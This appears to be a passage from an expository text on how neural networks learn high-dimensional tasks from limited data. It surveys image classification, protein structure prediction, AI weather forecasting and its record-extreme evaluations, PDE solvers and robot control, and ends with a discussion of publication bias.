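Larger inputs did not call for more examples. The weather network had by far the largest inputs and the fewest examples.

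### Photographs

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 in all. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million parameters on about 1,300 photographs for each of 1,000 classes. They also trained on random crops and mirror images, and used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. The network overfitted substantially when either was left out.

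In the 2012 ImageNet competition, the winning entry left the correct class out of its top five guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up, which used hand-designed image features. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent, and averaging the predictions of five lowered it to 16.4 per cent. Most of the lead therefore came from the switch to learned features, with a much smaller part from averaging.

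Three years later, the best error was below 4 per cent. In 2022, a model by Jiahui Yu and colleagues, pretrained on billions of images, classified 91.0 per cent of photographs correctly on its first guess. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6 per cent of the test labels are wrong, which leaves little room for measurable progress.

Networks that score well on ImageNet can do much worse on other photographs of the same kinds of objects. In 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues photographed household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, including a chair lying on its side. Leading networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these photographs than on ImageNet.

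### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, trained a network to predict the position of every non-hydrogen atom in a protein. Its main input is the protein's sequence lined up with those of related proteins. An input of 512 sequences, each 384 amino acids long, contains 196,608 letters. The related sequences contain clues to the shape, because when two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other.

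Laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, often after months or years of work on each. To get more training data, the team had a trained network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences. They then trained a new network on a mixture of known structures and confident predictions.

Much of the design reflects geometry. The network keeps a description of how each pair of amino acids is related and updates these descriptions in groups of three, because the distances between three points must be consistent with one another. Its final stage treats a protein the same way regardless of its position or orientation. These assumptions seem to greatly reduce the amount of data the network needs. When Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues rebuilt the system in 2022, 10,000 protein chains, about 8 per cent of the usual training set, gave nearly the same accuracy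 early in training as the full set.

CASP, a contest held every two years, tests predictions of protein structures that nobody has yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, some of whom had helped to judge the contest, found many of the predictions essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures (*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, 2021). AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains with no close match among its training structures.

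Accuracy drops sharply when a protein has fewer than about 30 known relatives, while having more than 100 improves it little. Without two large collections of genetic sequences from the environment, the average CASP score fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points. The network therefore needs a lot of data about each new protein as well as a large training set.

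AlphaFold 3 extended the method in 2024 to proteins bound to DNA or to small molecules such as drugs. In 2025, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested it and similar systems on about 2,600 newly published pairs of a protein and a small molecule. Accuracy fell steadily as the pairs became less like those in the training data. Some proteins switch between two shapes. In 2024, Devlina Chakravarty and colleagues found that AlphaFold captured the switch in only one of seven such proteins from outside its training set, even after hundreds of thousands of attempts.

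### Global weather

Conventional forecasting solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a supercomputer. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, trained a network on past weather instead. GraphCast takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then feeds its predictions back in to forecast up to ten days. Each state has 227 values, such as temperature and wind at various heights, for every point on a grid:

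721 × 1,440 × 227 = 235,680,480 values

The training data contain 56,980 states, four for each of the 14,245 days from 1979 to 2017. A linear rule that predicted each value from all the values in one state would have about 236 million weights per predicted value, with only about 57,000 examples to determine them.

The problem becomes much easier if the same local rule applies everywhere. Take a ring of 1,000 points on which the next value at each point depends only on that point and its two neighbours:

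next value at i = a × (value at i − 1) + b × (value at i) + c × (value at i + 1)

A learner with no built-in knowledge of this rule must estimate a million weights, which takes at least 1,000 states. If a, b and c are constrained to be the same at every point, there are only three unknowns, and a single state gives 1,000 equations for them. Neighbouring equations share two of their three inputs, and the equations are also correlated. If the values change slowly around the ring, neighbouring equations are nearly identical. If all the values are equal, the 1,000 equations determine only the sum a + b + c.

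GraphCast applies the same idea to the globe. It transfers the grid values to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the Earth, and each point then exchanges information with its neighbours in 16 rounds. Each round has its own small networks, which are the same at every point, so GraphCast needs only 36.7 million parameters. Each training state gives 40,962 examples of how a point responds to its surroundings, and the whole archive gives 2.3 billion.

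The number of independent examples is much smaller. By the formula for averaging correlated networks, K examples with an average correlation of r are equivalent to K/[1 + (K − 1)r] independent ones. Suppose r is 0.002 between mesh points, and states five days apart are independent. Each of these states is then equivalent to about 490 independent examples, and the whole archive to about 1.4 million. Both assumptions are illustrative, but the calculation shows how the number of independent examples can be far above 57,000 and still far below 2.3 billion.

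A local rule is physically reasonable because even a wind of 50 metres per second carries air only about 1,100 kilometres in six hours. But GraphCast can depart from a uniform local rule. Some links in its mesh span thousands of kilometres, and its inputs include latitude, longitude, the height of the land and whether a point is on land or sea, so it can learn that air behaves differently over mountains.

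GraphCast made the equivalent of about 175 passes through its training data, far more than the language models discussed earlier could make before overfitting. Memorisation was less of a danger because each state contains so many values to predict. The archive has about 370,000 target values per GraphCast parameter, so even though those values are correlated, the network is probably far too small to fit them all exactly.

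The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made the archive, called ERA5, by combining observations with a physics-based model, which fills the gaps between measurements. The data therefore also reflect known physics that GraphCast did not have to learn. Extending the training data back to 1959 brought little benefit.

### Accuracy and operational use

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's leading single forecast, on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. GraphCast had the lower error on 90 per cent of them. It produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, while ECMWF's more detailed forecast took about an hour on a large cluster. GraphCast's training on squared error had favoured blurred forecasts, which average over several possible outcomes. When the team blurred each system's forecasts by the amount that most reduced its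 error, GraphCast still had the lower error on 88 per cent of the combinations.

Later networks produce ensembles, which here means sets of different possible forecasts. This doesn't require averaging over separately trained networks, though designers can add this. Messori, Lau and colleagues note in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) that one of these networks, GenCast, outperformed ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 targets. ECMWF began running its own network, AIFS, operationally in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. The US weather service followed in December 2025 with a system based on GraphCast.

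Forecasts of tropical cyclones have improved too. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, whose forecasts Google has published in real time since June 2025. In tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble.

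Wind strength had been a weak point of such networks. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that FGN, another Google model, located about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble but tended to underestimate their peak winds. One cause is that the usual training grids are too coarse to show those winds. WeatherNext Cyclones was trained on about 10 megabytes of records from nearly 5,000 observed storms, as well as 20 terabytes of gridded weather data. Its wind forecasts were more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model.

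### Unprecedented weather

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai almost twice as much rain in 12 hours as any in the training data for that area. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that the neural networks GraphCast and AIFS predicted the rainfall almost correctly five days ahead. Similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere during the training period, and the networks had apparently learned from those. The team found no evidence that the networks had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai.

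The earlier paper *Can AI weather models predict out of distribution gray swan tropical cyclones* tested this more directly by retraining a network without some of the strongest cyclones. The network could not forecast category 5 storms when trained without any storms of categories 3 to 5. When these storms were removed from only one ocean basin, it kept some skill at forecasting them there. This supports the idea that a network can learn about one region's weather from examples in another.

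The evidence on record-breaking weather is more disputed. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, examined almost 250,000 local heat, cold and wind records set in 2020. The physics-based model HRES had lower errors than GraphCast and two other networks at nearly all lead times. The networks predicted too few records, and their errors were larger when the previous record was broken by a wider margin.

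Part of this follows from asking for a single forecast. Suppose the record is 42 degrees and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 44. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 41, which is below the record and three degrees too low if the record is broken. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Beyond the record*. Zhang and colleagues had tried to avoid the problem by also selecting days on which the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), however, the ranking depends strongly on the measure, and the models are similarly informative about extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) statistically adjusted each model's forecasts in the same way and found that GraphCast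 and another network, FuXi, were the most informative in most settings.

Comparing ensembles with each other is fairer, because each can assign some probability to a record. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on records set in 2022 and found that they outperformed ECMWF's ensemble for heat and cold in almost every comparison. For wind, their advantage was smaller when the new record exceeded the old one by a wider margin. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the same result for record heat and confirmed it with weather-station measurements.

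Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and still favoured physics-based models for record-breaking events, but their formal review left out preprints. The newer ensemble tests are better evidence on heat. The reviewed studies had mixed results on extreme rain, and their results on the intensity of extreme events tend to favour physics-based models.

### Differential equations

Some differential equations describe how a quantity, such as the value of a financial contract, depends on time and many other variables. Traditional methods compute the solution on a grid, and a grid with ten points for each of 100 variables has 10¹⁰⁰ points. Berner (2023), in *Mathematical Analysis of Deep Learning with Applications to Kolmogorov Equations*, explains how one class of these equations becomes an ordinary learning problem:

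1. Draw a random starting point x.
2. Simulate one random path from x to the final time.
3. Use the known final value at the end of the path as the label for x.

The solution at x is the average final value over all such paths. A network trained with squared error approaches this average, even though each label is very noisy. Generating new examples takes only computing time, so a shortage of data need not cause high variance.

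*Solving high-dimensional partial differential equations using deep learning* (Han, Jentzen and E, 2017) extended the approach to nonlinear equations with the deep BSDE method. Networks estimate how the solution changes along each simulated path, and training reduces the gap between the estimated and known final values. On three equations with 100 variables, the error was below 0.5 per cent. *A brief review of the Deep BSDE method* (2025) calls it the first method based on modern deep learning to handle general nonlinear equations of this size. *Algorithms for Solving High Dimensional PDEs* (2020) also covers random-sampling methods that don't use neural networks.

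Zheyuan Hu and colleagues solved equations in 100,000 variables in 2023, and Zekun Shi and colleagues solved equations in a million in 2024. Hu's team chose equations with known solutions so that they could check their answers. These solutions are built mainly from terms that each involve two or three neighbouring variables, so they are much less difficult than one would expect from the number of variables.

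Berner proves that for the simpler class of equations, the network size and number of examples needed for accuracy on average grow only as a power of the number of variables. The thesis also includes a proof that learning general ReLU networks to high accuracy at every point is intractable.

### Robots

In 2022, Anthony Brohan and colleagues at Google trained RT-1 to control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Its input included six recent images of 300 by 300 pixels, or 1.62 million numbers. The training data included 130,000 demonstrations that people had recorded with 13 robots over 17 months. Each demonstration gave many training examples, though successive images are nearly identical. The network's image layers had already been trained on ImageNet. Its designers also limited each component of the robot's movement to 256 possible values.

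RT-1 succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts at familiar instructions and 76 per cent at new ones. Earlier designs trained on the same demonstrations reached at best 72 and 52 per cent. The variety of tasks mattered more than the amount of data. Removing a quarter of the tasks, which made up only 3 per cent of the data, hurt performance on new instructions about as much as removing half of the data.

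By 2025, the company Physical Intelligence had a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not seen in training. Its model, π0.5, learned from about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, together with data from other robots and the web. But when Senyu Fei and colleagues tested several robot models in simulation that year, they found that modest changes, such as moving the camera, could cut success from 95 per cent in familiar conditions to below 30 per cent.

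### What follows from the successes

Object recognition is the clearest test of the 1992 forecast, because Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat had named it as a task that would take too many examples. The 1.3 million ImageNet photographs were enough, and people managed to collect them. Convolution is arguably the kind of built-in structure the 1992 argument called for, but the vision transformer of Touvron and colleagues, which assumes much less about images, learned from the same number of photographs. It was far more accurate than the convolutional network of 2012, though it relied on strong data augmentation.

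AlphaFold and GraphCast are weaker evidence against the forecast. They learned from feasible training sets, but their designers built in many assumptions about geometry and locality, as Geman and colleagues had recommended. The models' inputs also came from decades of organised work in biology and meteorology.

The number of inputs is a poor measure of difficulty, though none of these cases shows that high dimension is harmless. Enlarging a photograph from 224 to 448 pixels on each side by repeating every pixel raises the number of inputs to 602,112 without making the task harder in principle. Yet gradient descent failed to learn the parity of a secret subset of only 30 bits. The five systems differ in effective dimension, built-in structure and amount of data, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributed.

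Successes are also more likely to become known. Suppose that networks succeed on 20 of 100 high-dimensional tasks, and that researchers publish every success but only one failure in ten. The literature then contains 20 successes and 8 failures, so the success rate appears to be 71 per cent instead of 20. Blind contests such as CASP reduce this problem within a field, because the organisers score every entry. The problem remains when comparing fields, because people tend to set up contests where good data already exist. Researchers discovered the failure of the gene-perturbation models by comparing them with a rule that simply adds two effects together, and many published systems may never have been compared with such a simple rule.
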